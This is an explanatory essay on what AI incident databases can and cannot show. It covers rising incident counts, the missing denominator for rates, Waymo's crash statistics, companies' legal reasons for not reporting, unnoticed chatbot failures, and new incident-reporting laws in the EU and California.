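The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Until 2022 it recorded fewer than 100 a year. Editors added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, according to an *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), and 148 from May to July 2026, according to Atherton's later *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). These quarterly figures count incidents by when editors added them, not by when they happened.

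### What the database can show about a model

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen, and a collection of cases shows how varied the harms are. McGregor says that the Guardian relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale", and that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew on the project's work for its common framework for reporting incidents. Richards and colleagues mention a university course in which the database improved students' understanding of AI harms and made the harms seem more urgent.

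Incident databases are weak evidence about how any particular model works. If a chatbot invents a legal precedent and a lawyer cites it in a court filing, that is an incident, but it normally isn't one if the lawyer notices the mistake first, even though the model did the same thing. A rise in such incidents could therefore mean that models are inventing more precedents, that more lawyers are using models, or that lawyers have stopped checking.

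Other incidents involve no malfunction. When a criminal clones someone's voice to trick their parents, the tool succeeds at sounding like the person, but it fails if it is also supposed to avoid helping criminals. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that such cases don't fit one of the database's own taxonomies, which classifies the technical causes of failures.

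When a system did malfunction, the cause is often unknown. Journalists rarely have access to the system, and Paeth and colleagues warn that even its developer may lack the necessary information. A customer may have modified the system, for instance, or nobody may have kept adequate logs. In the taxonomy of technical causes, annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and record their reasons. This makes it harder to mistake a guess for a finding, but it doesn't fill in the missing information. Product names cause another problem, because the model behind a name may have changed completely between two incidents.

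A thorough investigation can make a single incident far more informative. Richards and colleagues describe Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. Macrae could do this because official investigators had already published their findings, but most incidents in the database never get such an investigation.

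### Using the reports to study responsibility

Richards and colleagues accept that the database has not achieved its original aim of helping engineers avoid each other's mistakes. They argue that press reports are still a good source on how people respond after an AI system causes harm, including who apologises, sues or demands a new law.

In almost 45% of incidents, the organisation that built the system also operated it. In 9.4%, both the developer and the operator were unknown, and four in five of these incidents involved deepfakes.

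They then examined reports that editors had tagged as responses to an incident. The tag was meant for official statements by a developer or operator, but only 5 of the 163 tagged reports fitted that description. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but gave no useful detail about what they had learned.

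Most of the other tagged reports described reactions from victims, parents, lawmakers and others. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. One victim and her mother lobbied in Washington, the state committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable company to blame doesn't make a response more likely. Incidents where the developer was also the operator made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Incidents where the developer and operator were both unknown made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those 48.

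The first difference, about 16 incidents where one would expect 22, could be chance. The second, about 14 instead of 4 or 5, is too large for that, but it may partly reflect how the editors worked. Overall, 3.4% of reports had the tag. If every report had that chance of getting it, an incident with 30 reports would have a 65% chance of a tagged response. The deepfake cases that caused a public outcry attracted many reports. The result is therefore decent evidence that people react strongly when they have nobody to hold responsible, but weak evidence about how companies behave.

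The researchers also suggest that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to ordinary users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when it harmed an organisation. They call this evidence tentative, which seems right given so few cases. Their method is more promising than any single finding, because comparing similar incidents with and without a response provides the comparison group that the database otherwise lacks.

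### Counts without a denominator

The rise from 233 incidents to 362 doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that turning a count into a rate requires a denominator, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. Nobody knows that number for almost any use of AI.

The count depends on three things:

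reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that get reported

When the number of incidents in a database doubles, harms per use may have risen or fallen, depending on how use and the share of incidents reported have changed. If use has tripled and the share reported is the same, harms per use have fallen by a third. If use has tripled and the share reported has doubled, harms per use have fallen by two thirds. If neither has changed, harms per use have doubled.

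There are some figures for AI use, but they are hard to match to the incidents. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. That is a nearly sixfold increase, while the database's annual count of incidents rose by only 55%. The resulting drop of almost three quarters in incidents per message would be a poor measure of how the failure rate changed, because the count includes car crashes and voice-cloning scams, which have little to do with how many messages people send to ChatGPT.

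The OECD runs a separate monitor that finds incidents in the news automatically. Its monthly total reached 435 in January 2026, although the OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share provides a denominator, but the denominator is the amount of news coverage, so a month with many product launches would lower the share without making anyone safer.

Surveys are better than incident databases for estimating how common incidents are, because they also include organisations that had none. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may therefore have become more frequent without spreading to more organisations, although the survey counted only incidents that respondents knew about and were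 willing to admit.

Even with good records, people may disagree about what to count when calculating a rate of harm. Santoro gives three options for hospitals: every patient encounter in which an AI system was active, every clinical decision made with its help, or every output it produced. As an invented example, suppose ten patients come to harm in a year in which a hospital has 10,000 such encounters, 50,000 AI-assisted decisions and a million AI outputs. The rate is then one in 1,000 encounters, one in 5,000 decisions or one in 100,000 outputs. All three are correct, though a company selling the system would presumably prefer to report the lowest. None of them shows that AI caused the harm, which would require a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

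### Driverless cars, where the miles are known

Santoro's main exception is driverless cars. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and the cars record their mileage, so anyone with both figures can calculate crashes per million miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). The analysis is the company's own, and its result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But a list of Waymo's crashes, however long, could not have supported a conclusion like this.

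Individual failures can still reveal problems that the injury rate doesn't show. In the same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the episode would not have changed its injury rate. But it revealed a specific weakness, and the company stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

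A good average can hide a serious fault. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles everywhere, while driverless cars have 3 near roadworks, which make up 1% of their miles, and 0.15 elsewhere. The driverless cars then average about 0.18 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers, but near roadworks they have three times as many. (Apart from the 82%, these numbers are invented.) A city deciding whether to allow the cars needs the average, but engineers also need to know about the roadworks.

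### Why companies keep quiet

The press can report only the incidents it learns about. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent rich countries, famous companies, spectacular events and anything reported in English. They expect it to miss harms inside private organisations and harms to marginalised people. A company may have many entries just because it is well known or has a lot of products.

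The people who know most about AI failures work for the companies that make the systems. McGregor had hoped that these companies would contribute their own records, but eight years later they have hardly done so, and McGregor blames the law. Someone suing for damages has to show harm, and their lawyers would look for a candid internal account of what went wrong, which gives the companies a strong reason not to write one. The risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting.

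McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without creating new liabilities. This might well make a company's products safer, but other companies and the public would learn little from it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes how the aviation industry shares more, through a voluntary reporting scheme that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. NASA has no power over airlines and removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975.

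NASA's aviation incident reporting scheme may be hard to copy. US railways have a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Fear of liability does seem to discourage reporting in other fields, though. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

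### Failures that users don't mention

Companies can't report failures they never hear about. Potts and Sudhof studied such failures in 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. Because they sampled ordinary conversations instead of complaints, they could calculate what share of the conversations contained failures.

AI models looked for signs of trouble in each conversation, such as a frustrated user or an AI that ignored a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of those signs to decide whether the conversation had failed, and it found failures in 63% of conversations. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. Only 12% of the failures were clearly visible, and the rest were mixed. Someone who looked only for complaints and corrections would have missed most of the failures.

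Three patterns were especially common. In the first, the user left. In the second, the model answered a different question from the one the user meant, plausibly enough that the mistake went unnoticed. In the third, the model gave a wrong answer confidently and the user accepted it, which looks very much like a success in the transcript.

The 79% probably overstates how often users overlook a failure or keep quiet about one. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so could not comment on the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The labels are also uncertain. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed well on which conversations had failed and how visibly, with a kappa of 0.84, but both read the same summaries. When each read the conversations instead, kappa fell to 0.62. Agreement between two AI models doesn't show that the users would have called these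 conversations failures.

Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the original requests to four newer models, from 2025 and 2026, and the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. They also found that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the original users never saw the new answers and so couldn't complain about them.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. This could mislead an AI developer who relies on complaints. A model might attract more complaints about its code than about its factual answers just because wrong code is easier to spot.

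### What the law requires companies to report

New laws will require some companies to report some incidents. Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions that had such rules specifically for general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. Santoro wrote in April 2026 that this requirement would take effect in August, but that date was already in some doubt because the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and sets up a hotline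 for the public.

Both laws cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure to collect and analyse such reports on a large scale did not yet exist. A bill introduced in Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents and work towards federal reporting.

Reporting rules limited to serious incidents will leave out most near misses. Paeth and colleagues note that the EU defines a serious incident by the harm involved. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI is at all similar, a regulator told only about major harm will learn of a tiny fraction of the events that could have served as warnings. Other industries usually collect near misses through voluntary schemes, and Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need both mandatory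 and voluntary reporting.

Mandatory reports could contain more information about causes than press coverage does. The EU lets a company send an incomplete report quickly and add to it after investigating. But companies may look for ways around the rules. Some US states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies failed to report thefts even when the key had been stolen too. After states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, which suggests the duty to report also made companies more careful.

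None of this produces a denominator. Santoro wrote that neither the EU, the US authorities nor the OECD had solved that problem. Regulators could ask companies to report a system's usage along with its incidents. A company that runs a chatbot, for example, can count its conversations, though it would be much harder to count those in which a wrong answer could have hurt someone.
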